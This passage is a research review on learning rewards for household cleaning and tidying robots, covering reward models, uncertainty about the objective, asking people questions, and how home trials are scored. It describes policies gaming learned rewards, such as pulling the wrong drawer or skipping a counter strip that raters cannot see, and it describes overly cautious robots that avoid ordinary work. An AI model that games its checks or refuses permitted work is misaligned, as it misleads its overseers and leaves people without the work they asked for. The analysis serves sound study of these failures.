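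Two further tests show why the repair works. In the first, the program redrew the scene without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased, so redrawing alone did not fix the problem. In the second, the researchers tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld reward from nearly every successful attempt.

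The repair depends on a simulator that records where everything is, and on an instruction that names the right objects. "Open the middle drawer" does, but "clean the kitchen" names no particular object, so it doesn't specify whether the program should put the crumbs back. The repair also hides side effects. If a robot knocked over a vase while opening the drawer, the program would stand the vase up again before Robometer scored the scene, and the robot would lose no reward for the accident. This is the vase problem that Amodei and colleagues described.

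For another repair, the team trained a small success classifier on 384 simulator-labelled attempts at the drawer task, including some by policies that had learned to exploit earlier rewards. Policies trained on the classifier's output improved by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. This method needs no redrawing, but someone has to collect and label new examples for every task.

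### What a success rate leaves out

The good results with reward models are compatible with the wrong-drawer results. In the bowl task of Liang and colleagues, Robometer reported no false successes on a table full of other objects. In the drawer task, it could hardly distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. A likely reason is that a bowl looks different from the things around it, while two drawers differ mainly in their position. The stacking scores fit this explanation. Attempts that stacked a near-red decoy averaged between 0.52 and 0.67, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for a blue one. A home has many objects that are hard to tell apart, such as two similar sponges, one for dishes and one for the floor.

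Reward models are also easier to trust when they bring a robot close to perfect performance than when they bring it from poor to mediocre, because a higher success rate leaves fewer trials in which the robot can do something else. A robot that succeeds in 85 percent of trials can make wrong-object failures in at most 15 percent. The drawer policies trained on Robometer succeeded in only 27 percent, so other habits could appear in far more of their trials.

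But a robot with a high success rate can still cause damage, because it can complete the task and do something else as well. Across all eight Robometer runs on the drawer task, success rose by 10.0 points. About half of that increase came from attempts where the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one further out. With the ground-truth reward, the share was about a quarter. The success rate includes all of these attempts, although a household might object if a robot opened the oven along with the dishwasher.

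On average, more accurate reward models seem to train better robots, and the best ones sometimes come close to a human judge. But a rising success rate is not evidence that the robot has learned nothing else. Finding that out requires separately measuring what the robot did to everything around it.

The wrong-object results come from two simulated tasks, and the team tried only one of them on a real arm. The policies were small and specialised, and a larger policy that handles language better might pull the wrong drawer less often. The main experiments used Robometer and RoboReward 8B, not the newer models that have since done better on recorded video. The averaging that hid the failure would affect any reward model, but it is not yet known how often the newer ones confuse two drawers.

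### Wiping and tidying

None of these experiments trained a robot to clean. The closest tasks were household jobs such as taking a bowl out of a rack or putting a lid on a pot, which have a clear end, unlike cleaning a counter.

Robots have learned to wipe by reinforcement learning, but with hand-designed rewards. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier robot that learned to wipe up liquid spills this way, controlling only the position of its arm and not how hard it pressed. They note that most learned wiping methods deal with simple marks on one kind of surface, such as a whiteboard, and they know of none designed for sticky stains.

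Tidying is slightly further along. In *SLAC* (2025), a real robot practises pushing rubbish across a table onto a tray, and sweeping it off the table into a bag in its other hand. Each task has a hand-written reward that adds up several terms. In the bag task, the robot earns reward for looking at the rubbish, moving towards it and pushing it off the table. As described, the last term does not mention the bag, so the robot could also earn it when rubbish lands on the floor.

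## Formal models of a robot that is unsure of its objective

The robots in the training experiments learned to maximise whatever score they received. A robot can instead treat a reward as evidence about the objective. It assigns a probability to each possible objective, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and accounts for the remaining uncertainty when it acts.

### The first pet bowl

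Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the reward that a designer wrote. The designer had certain situations in mind, so the written reward is good evidence about what they want in those situations and poor evidence about anything else. The probability that *w* is the true reward is proportional to

P(*w*) × exp(*k* × V(*w*)) ÷ Z(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability the robot gives to candidate *w* before it sees the written reward. V(*w*) is the value, according to *w*, of how a robot following the written reward behaves in the training rooms. The number *k* is larger if the robot assumes a more skilful designer. Z(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just because it assigns a high value to all behaviour.

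Suppose the designer writes a reward of 1 for each loose object removed from the floor, and the training rooms contain only sweet wrappers. The designer could instead have written a reward that makes the robot leave the wrapper. One candidate for the true reward assigns 1 to binning a wrapper and another assigns −1, while both assign 0 to leaving it. If *k* is 3, the first candidate has a likelihood of exp(3) ÷ (exp(3) + 1), or 0.95, and the second has a likelihood of exp(−3) ÷ (exp(−3) + 1), or 0.05. If the candidates were equally likely before, the robot is now 95 percent sure that wrappers should be binned.

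The robot then encounters a pet bowl for the first time. The written reward gives 1 for removing it, but no training room had a bowl. Candidates that differ only in how they score bowls therefore have the same V and the same Z, so their relative probabilities do not change, and a robot that started with even odds that bowls should stay still has even odds.

The robot also needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. If it maximises the average reward, it will remove the bowl despite a 2 percent chance that doing so is worth −20, because the average is still 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a worst-case rule. The program draws a sample of candidates, scores each plan by its lowest reward under any of them, and picks the plan with the highest score. If the sample includes the −20 candidate, the robot leaves the bowl alone.

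"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method it is named after on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the designer's reward favoured reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, which the designer had not considered. Robots that took the reward literally entered the lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors recognised.

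All the methods did much worse when software sorted each square into dirt, grass or target before computing the reward, partly because it sometimes labelled lava as "target". A household robot could have the same trouble if its camera software has categories only for floor, furniture and rubbish. The software may label the bowl as rubbish, and the robot then has no sign that the object is new.

### What an intact vase shows

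The state of a lived-in room also gives a robot evidence about preferences that nobody stated. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) considers a robot whose owner forgot to mention a vase. People have been walking around the room for some time, so if they didn't care about the vase, it would probably be broken by now.

Their method considers every past that could have led to the present room:

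P(room now | objective) = sum over all histories ending in this room of P(history | objective)

The robot then picks the objective that is most probable given the room's current state and how plausible each objective was beforehand. Suppose a careless person breaks the vase on 20 percent of walks through the room and a careful person never does. If both kinds of person are equally common, an intact vase after one walk makes it 56 percent likely that the person is careful. After ten walks, a careless person would have left the vase intact only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the probability that the person is careful rises to 90 percent. If the vase stands where nobody walks, its survival is not evidence of what people want.

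The main alternative is a *side-effect penalty*, which charges the robot for changing things. The simplest kind charges for any difference from the starting state:

reward = task reward − λ × size of the change

*Relative reachability* penalizes the robot only for changes that make other states harder to reach than they would be if it had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily a robot can reach a state as γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps needed and γ is at most 1. With γ at 0.9, a chair that the robot can put back in three steps scores 0.73, while a broken vase scores 0 because the robot can't restore it. Shah and colleagues used the version with γ equal to 1, in which the number of steps doesn't matter and the robot is penalized only for what it can't undo.

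They compared the methods in small grid worlds:

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, which the instruction omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
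| Vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in one place. Inference from the room failed on the distant vase because the person would never have gone near it. When the program did not assume a particular starting point for the person, it accounted for routes past the vase and avoided breaking it.

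Both penalties suit a robot that has to cross a room better than one that has to clean it. Cleaning changes the room, so the simple penalty applies to every stain the robot removes. Relative reachability penalizes the robot for throwing out rubbish it can't get back, even if everyone wants the rubbish gone.

A robot that infers preferences from the state of a room can make useful changes, but it can also mistake a by-product for a goal. In the battery test, one battery was missing and the train was running. The method inferred that the person wanted a running train, but also that they wanted fewer batteries. Similarly, a robot that finds dirty plates in the sink might infer that the household likes them there. The inference also depends on how long the person is assumed to have been acting. When the method assumed that someone had spent 100 steps collecting only two apples, it inferred that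 they didn't care much about apples. A robot could likewise infer from months of dust on a shelf that the household doesn't mind dust.

These tests gave the program a full description of how its world worked and a hand-written list of what might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removes much of that help by training a program to simulate backwards from the present state. The paper still concludes that the state of the world can't completely replace other information about the reward.

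### Ask, bin or leave

A robot that is unsure of its objective can also ask what the person wants. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows. The robot learns about the reward from what the person does and says. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) helped introduce the idea. The robot gains nothing by covering its camera, because the shared reward depends on the mess and not on the camera's image of it.

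Suppose a robot finds a piece of paper on the floor. Binning rubbish is worth 1, binning something the owner values costs 50, asking costs 0.2, and leaving the paper is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the paper is rubbish and the owner always answers correctly, the average values are:

bin without asking = *p* − 50 × (1 − *p*)

ask, then bin only rubbish = *p* − 0.2

Binning the paper without asking is better than asking only if 50 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.2, so the robot must be more than 99.6 percent sure. Asking is better than leaving the paper if *p* is above 20 percent.

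| Chance that it is rubbish | Bin | Ask | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −44.9 | −0.1 | 0 | Leave |
| 50% | −24.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | −1.55 | 0.75 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0 | Ask |
| 99.8% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | Bin |

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a robot gives each paper in a pile a 99.8 percent chance of being rubbish, but only 95 percent of them are, it bins them all without asking and loses 1.55 per paper on average.

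People can also provide information without being asked. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger games than earlier methods could. In the solutions, the person chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted them as lessons. For example, an owner might pick up a wrapper but leave the drawing beside it to show the robot that the drawing should stay. But what the robot learns from an action depends on its model of how the person behaves in general, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains. If the owner left the drawing only because the phone rang, a robot that expects lessons will wrongly infer that the owner wants it left there.

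### Too cautious to help

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The worst-case rule can even keep the robot from doing ordinary work. In the wrapper example, 5 percent of the probability remained on the candidate that favors leaving wrappers on the floor. A sample of 20 candidates has a 62 percent chance of including that one at least once, and the robot would then leave the wrappers.

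Excessive caution also appeared in the largest assistance game so far. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help people build houses in a game based on Minecraft. The assistant could see the person's actions but not the plan of the house, which was one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. It gained a point for each correct block and lost a point for each wrong one. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so with a standard learning method it learned to build almost nothing.

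Laidlaw and colleagues solved this by training a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then using those predictions to choose moves. With this assistant, a simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the assistant built 27 percent of the house. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

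This is good evidence that a program can be useful while unsure of a complicated objective. That evidence does not extend to dirt, because every block in the game is visible and the software counts the correct ones exactly.

A cleaning robot can also reduce the need for caution by choosing actions that people can reverse. Suppose it puts papers it is unsure about in a basket by the door instead of the bin, which changes the reward for a mistake from -50 to -2. If the reward for a correct choice is still 1, the robot can act without asking once it is 90 percent sure.

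### An objective missing from the list

All these calculations assume that the true objective, or something close to it, is among the candidates. If it isn't, more evidence can make the robot confident in a wrong answer. Suppose every candidate values paper by whether it is clean, untorn and recent. A child's torn drawing then counts as rubbish under all of them. The robot may be 99.9 percent sure and bin the drawing without asking. It calculates an expected value of 0.95 for doing so, but the actual result is a loss of 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work well in such a case.

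One reply is to have the robot look for behaviour that none of its candidate objectives explains. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes earlier methods that flag such behaviour. If the owner keeps taking drawings back out of the bin, the robot could notice that its list of objectives is incomplete. This works only after somebody has corrected the robot, and nobody can retrieve a drawing that has left with the rubbish collection.

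Another is to reserve some probability for reasons that aren't on the list. But with the costs above, if the robot reserves more than 0.4 percent for the possibility that an object is valuable for an unknown reason, it will always ask before binning anything, even a sweet wrapper. The reserve has to shrink as the robot gains experience with each kind of object, and the designer has to decide how fast.

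### Several reward models instead of one

A reward model that outputs a single score doesn't indicate how reliable that score is. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same job, often on the same data but from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where the training examples determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere, so the spread of their scores is a rough measure of uncertainty.

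Suppose three models score a video of a robot binning a pet bowl at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all three score a half-wiped counter at 0.6. The average favours binning the bowl, by 0.70 to 0.60. The lowest score favours wiping the counter, by 0.6 to 0.3. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that lies between the two:

cautious reward = −β × log(average of exp(−score ÷ β))

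Here β is the size of the KL penalty. With β at 0.25, the bowl video scores 0.53 and the counter video 0.60, so wiping ranks higher. A very large β gives the average score, and a very small one gives the lowest.

Some designers instead encourage the policy to seek out disagreement. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) adds a bonus where the reward models' predictions differ, so that the policy visits states where the learned reward is uncertain. That can speed up learning in a simulator, but in a home it would encourage the robot to experiment with objects such as the pet bowl.

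An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. If each model has an independent error of about 0.2, averaging 16 models reduces the independent error to 0.05, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of models. But if all 16 also overrate greasy counters by 0.3, the average still overrates them by 0.3. The models agree on this mistake, so the robot has no reason to be cautious. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about disagreement among judges in general.

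Experiments with language models showed the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when the models differed from the start of their training rather than only in the last stage. A household robot that combines Robometer and RoboReward 4B may therefore have the same problem, since the two share a base VLM.

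Reward models built in different ways can make the same error. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three robot reward models: one trained on altered recordings of successes, one that prompts GPT-5, and a vision-language model trained to score progress. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. On pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72 to 77 percent of the time. On tool-use tasks, such as erasing a whiteboard, they matched people 52 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

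Tian and colleagues argue for training on many more real failures, and report that showing the GPT-5 model even a few failure videos brought its rankings closer to people's. Force and touch sensors might also help, because their errors rarely have the same cause as a camera's.

### Choosing the question

Disagreement can also tell the robot which questions to ask. A person's choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out, so a badly chosen question wastes effort. A common rule picks the pair of clips with the highest *information gain*:

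gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the models' predictions

Suppose one model gives a 90 percent chance that the owner prefers the first clip and another gives 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models give 50 percent, the gain is 0 because their predictions are the same.

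Retraining a whole ensemble after each answer takes a lot of computing. Zhou and Biyik instead track the uncertainty of one network along a few directions in which its weights can change. On simulated benchmarks, their method predicted preferences at least as well as ensembles and ran much faster.

Asking for a demonstration can make a robot's learned reward worse if the person doesn't know what the robot needs. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug past a laptop and a person. When the robot named the thing it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale of 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The effects are small, and the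 researchers made sure the robot always named the right thing.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same team replaced demonstrations with choices between two movements. Their program asks mainly about whatever the earlier demonstrations taught badly. In simulation, it did 13.0 percent better than a standard method after five questions and 11.3 percent better after ten. The largest gap was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one setting. In a test with 12 people, who watched simulated movements, both the targeted questions and an explanation of what to look at improved the learned reward. But explanations can narrow the answers too much. In simulation, when the earlier teaching had missed only one thing, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers didn't show how to balance that thing against the rest.

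A VLM can label some comparisons in place of people. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) had a VLM label every comparison and passed only the uncertain ones to people, which reduced human labels by up to half on simulated tasks. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relied on a VLM's labels and chose comparisons whose options the VLM could easily tell apart. It averaged 88.9 percent success on robot benchmarks, 23.3 points more than the methods it was compared with, and a real Mobile ALOHA robot learned three tasks this way.

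Neither method asks a person to check comparisons on which the VLM is confident, so its confident mistakes go unnoticed. Asking about the highest-rated frames, as Singh and colleagues did, does catch these mistakes. A cleaning robot probably needs to ask both about cases where its models disagree, which reveal gaps in its knowledge, and about cases with high scores, which reveal errors that all its models share.

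### How many questions people will answer

The ask-or-act rule changes quickly as people lose patience. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the robot should ask only when it is between 50 and 99 percent sure that the object is rubbish. If the penalty is 1, the robot should never ask and has to decide for itself whether to bin or leave each object.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a service robot that works out which object a person means by asking about features such as colour or shape, favouring questions that people find easy to answer. In a test with 120 scenes, it identified the right object 88.5 percent of the time. That may be accurate enough for fetching a cup, but it is far below the 99.6 percent needed for binning something valuable.

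Choosing between movements also takes less physical effort than demonstrating them. Merker and colleagues compared two groups of 12 people, whose ratings of physical effort on a standard workload questionnaire averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding the arm. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, could be due to chance.

The timing of a robot's questions also matters. In *EgoAsk*, 18 people tidied five objects at a time while wearing smart glasses, through which a robot system asked up to three questions per object. On a seven-point scale, people rated the interruption at 3.20 when the questions came during the task and 2.28 when they came afterwards, though the evidence for this difference is weak. But recalling what they had been doing took more effort when the questions came afterwards (5.33 compared with 3.56). Eleven of the 18 preferred questions during the task,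 five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to teach without being asked.

Each session lasted about an hour, so the study didn't test whether people would still answer after a month. At three questions per object, a room with 60 stray objects would produce 180 questions. The robot can ask fewer questions if it remembers the answers. If one question about old receipts settles what to do with the next 20, the penalty for asking is only 0.01 per receipt. Remembering doesn't help if the owner's wishes change from week to week, as some people's arrangements did in the surveys, because the robot would have to keep asking about the same receipts.

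## Household robots in use: who judges the work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that cleaning and lawn-mowing robots were already a $10 billion market in early 2026. A robot vacuum usually stops when its map shows that it has covered the floor. Robots that fold towels or pick up toys were still mostly in company trials. They have no equivalent signal, so a person has to decide whether the job is done. That person may be a paid rater, a company tester, a remote operator or the owner, and each checks different things.

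### A verdict on every attempt

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trains its robots on people's verdicts. In its paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a two-armed robot that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then improves through practice with a method called RECAP:

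1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.
3. The training program uses the predictions to mark each recorded action as positive or negative. The policy learns from both kinds, with the mark as part of its input.
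4. The robot goes back to work with the mark always set to positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that earned that mark.

Every step before the last earns a reward of −1. The last step earns 0 if the person labelled the attempt a success, and a large penalty if they labelled it a failure. A successful attempt therefore earns about −300 if it takes 300 steps and about −200 if it takes 200.

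One label at the end doesn't show which of the 300 steps helped. The value function spreads the verdict over the steps through a quantity called the *advantage*:

advantage = rewards over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 100 more steps, a value of −100. Ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so those ten steps went better than expected. If the arm instead crumples the fold and the prediction rises to 120, the advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30. An action gets the positive mark if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task. The operators' corrections always get the positive mark, which assumes that the operators act well.

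RECAP's value function also reflects the robot's own slow and failed attempts, unlike Robometer's time-based progress targets. The researchers retrain the value function after each round of practice, so new labels can correct its errors about new behaviour if the raters notice what went wrong.

The raters work to a definition of success for each task:

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit |
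|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked in a corner of the table | 200 seconds |
| Varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | The shirt folded correctly and placed on a stack | 500 seconds |
| Double espresso | Every step completed without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee | 200 seconds |
| Cardboard box | A flat sheet turned into a finished box and stacked | 600 seconds |

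The final policies succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts at every task except varied laundry. On varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

In a later version of the paper, Amin and colleagues (2026) say they tested each policy in the same setting where it had practised. The success rates are therefore good evidence that practice works, but weak evidence about how the robot would do in someone else's home. The two-hour run took place in a new home, but the lack of interruptions shows only that nothing went badly enough for someone to step in, not how often the robot succeeded.

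Physical Intelligence has since introduced a successor, π0.7, which can follow instructions in unfamiliar settings, including multi-stage jobs with kitchen appliances.

### What the raters insist on

The raters judge several qualities of each attempt, such as how neat a fold is and where the garment ends up, and the researchers combine these into a single label. In one experiment, the policy followed that label closely. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the robot often folded it wrongly, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of practice of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

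A household could in principle teach its own standards this way, but that would take far more work than a household would do. Each round for the box task used 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or up to 160 hours of robot time, and a person had to label every attempt and set up the next one. Amin and colleagues list this reliance on human labelling, corrections and resetting as a limitation.

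Training also doesn't reward the robot for meeting a standard that the raters don't check, and the time penalty can reward it for falling short. The espresso policy can wipe down the machine with a towel, but the researchers did not measure how well it does this. Suppose they used RECAP to train a robot to wipe a kitchen counter, with one step per second. Wiping the whole counter takes 200 seconds, and skipping the strip behind the toaster saves 20. If the raters can't see that strip, they label both jobs as successes. The full job scores about −200 and the partial one about −180, so training favours the partial one.

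An occasional closer look could reverse this. Suppose the penalty for failure is 1,000 and a rater looks behind the toaster in a fraction *q* of attempts. Skipping the strip then earns, on average,

−180 − 1,000 × *q*

This is worse than −200 when *q* is above 2 percent, or one attempt in 50. The idea is the same as in the scheme of Amodei and colleagues, where a few thorough inspections keep the quick checks accurate. But training the value function also requires enough of these failures, and at that rate 600 attempts would provide at most about 12.

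The reported success rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it also comes from human raters. If the raters can't see behind the toaster when they label the practice attempts, they probably won't see behind it in the final test.

### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran a test that was closer to ordinary housework. Its robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 percent of the trials.

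Park (2026) reproduces Figure's counts and rules in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers. For each chore, Figure compared two policies that learned from the same examples of the chore, recorded elsewhere. One of the policies had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour.

| Chore | Rule for success | Without Index | With Index |
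|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The robot had one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. The rules gave no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were not in the training examples for the chores. Figure used one fixed version of each policy throughout and did not choose that version based on the results.

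The two policies differed only in their training on Index, so the comparison is strong evidence that this training helped. The robots did not train on the score, so they could not learn to exploit it, and the test provides no evidence about what they would do if they were trained on it.

It is less clear who applied the rules. ifanr's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, does not identify the scorers but describes the evaluation as blind, which usually means that they did not know which policy they were watching. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the homes, so outsiders can check some of the work. Four hours is about 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, so the video can hardly show them all at normal speed.

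### One toy on the floor

An all-or-nothing rule makes a robot look less capable on long chores than on short ones. Suppose each of 14 toys has the same chance of reaching the basket, whatever happens to the others. For the robot to complete 40 percent of trials, that chance must be about 94 percent, since 0.94¹⁴ is roughly 0.4. For the towels it would be about 89 percent. Under these assumptions the robot was better with toys than with towels, although its success rate was much lower in the toy trials. A parent who came home to 13 toys in the basket and one on the floor might be quite pleased, but the trial would be a failure under Figure's rule.

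The choice of unit also complicates comparisons between companies. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that a robot from Sunday Robotics, a competitor, succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold a single garment, or 99.1 percent. At the same reliability, it would fold four garments in a row about 96 percent of the time. That is still far above Figure's 62 percent, but the garments and conditions were different too, so the gap doesn't show how much better one robot is than the other.

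Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, pointed to Figure's 183 failures and argued that a useful robot must be reliable as well as able to cope with new places. Zhao has a commercial interest in the comparison, but his point is reasonable. Every failure counts equally in the score, but a household would mind a knocked-over lamp much more than an unfolded towel.

### What the rules left out

Figure chose chores for which success is fairly easy to define. Every toy goes in the same basket, so the robot doesn't need to know where a family keeps its building blocks. Figure supplied the toys and bedding, and its staff scattered them before each trial, so the robot didn't come across things somebody might want to keep, such as a child's drawing. The homes were rented for the test, and Figure's rules determined the results, rather than the opinion of anyone who lived there.

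None of the three chores involves removing dirt. A bed can pass with stained sheets, as long as the pillows and duvet are in the right place. Figure showed a robot wiping surfaces in a living room in March, according to eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* (2026), but the September test did not include wiping. ifanr's reviewer was disappointed that there were only three tasks and wanted to see the robot wipe a mirror. The reviewer also doubted that rented homes have the mess of daily life, such as building bricks on the carpet or a charging cable between the sofa cushions.

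A company can reasonably begin with chores it knows how to score. But a success rate of 56 percent on these three is weak evidence of how well a robot would do chores that are harder to check, which include most cleaning.

### Tests chosen by outsiders

Rivière and Denain, who are outside the companies, reviewed the evidence on six household tasks for reliability, speed, cost and whether a skill carries over to new homes and objects. In February 2026 they judged laundry folding and tidying to be the closest to real use. Robots were still unreliable at parts of kitchen cleaning and plant watering. They had done only parts of cooking tasks, and none had closed a rubbish bag and carried it out from start to finish.

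The review also lists coping with unexpected states of an object, such as dried food instead of fresh, as an open problem even for the most advanced tasks. Li and Holladay's planner, which estimates how firmly a stain sticks, addresses a similar difficulty, but only in simulation.

Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would open a large consumer market, even at around $20,000. Figure's later result of 56 percent is well short of that, although it was measured on different chores and under a strict rule. Speed matters less at home than in a factory, because a robot that works while its owner is out can be five times slower than a person and still be useful.

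Outside reviewers still rely largely on evidence that companies release. When Figure launched its current robot, Figure 03, The Decoder noted that there were no independent benchmarks and that every demonstration had come from the company. One way to avoid this is for an outsider to set the tasks, as the roboticist Benjie Holson did in September 2025 with the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of challenges ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt.

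Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that robots soon managed challenges Holson had expected to take many years. But Rivière and Denain put the average reliability of Physical Intelligence's robots on the Olympic tasks at about 52 percent. Both accounts can be right, because one success shows that a robot can do a task, while a household needs it to work nearly every time.

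### When a person steers the robot

Some home robots come with human help. In October 2026, 1X was taking pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid that costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. Salvador reports that NEO will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs. ifanr describes NEO as more dependent on people, with operators in virtual-reality headsets taking over for almost anything complex, such as loading a dishwasher or folding a sweater.

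A dishwasher loaded by remote operation is evidence of what the robot's hands can do and how well the operator works. It is very weak evidence about a learned reward, because the operator chooses the movements and can see when the last plate is in. The operator's judgement may still influence the robot later. According to ifanr, 1X trains its model on recordings of remote operation and video of everyday life at home. If operators tend to stop once the visible part of the counter is clean, a robot that learns to imitate them will probably stop there too.

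The owner can open the dishwasher, feel the counter or notice that a favourite cup is missing. That makes the owner a better judge than a rater watching a video, but the verdict may never reach the training program in a useful form. If a robot does three jobs a day and its owner cancels the subscription after a month, the company learns that something was wrong with about 90 jobs taken together, but not which ones or why.

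Asking the owner about each job would give better labels but try the owner's patience. Having staff review video would spare the owner but require more footage from inside the home. Salvador warns that buyers need to know when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings. Salvador also includes supervision and the time spent correcting failures in the cost of a chore. When an owner refolds the towels without reporting the problem, a company that counts finished jobs will miss that time.

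### Checking the successes again

Trials in homes can show how a robot handles a bed pushed against the wall and whether it keeps working for hours, but they usually lack a second measurement of the result. A scorer following Figure's rules looks for toys and would notice one left on the floor, but would miss an earring put in the basket with the toys, or bacteria on a worktop that looks clean, which hospital inspectors often miss too.

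Owners may also not notice mistakes like the earring until later. The owner might look for it a week afterwards, when the job already counts as a success and the policy may have learned from it. A company could let owners correct old labels, but it would also have to work out which of the week's jobs was responsible.

In Liang and colleagues' bowl task, most of the attempts that RoboReward scored as successes were failures. Human scorers in a home are probably much more accurate on visible chores, but their accuracy still needs to be measured.

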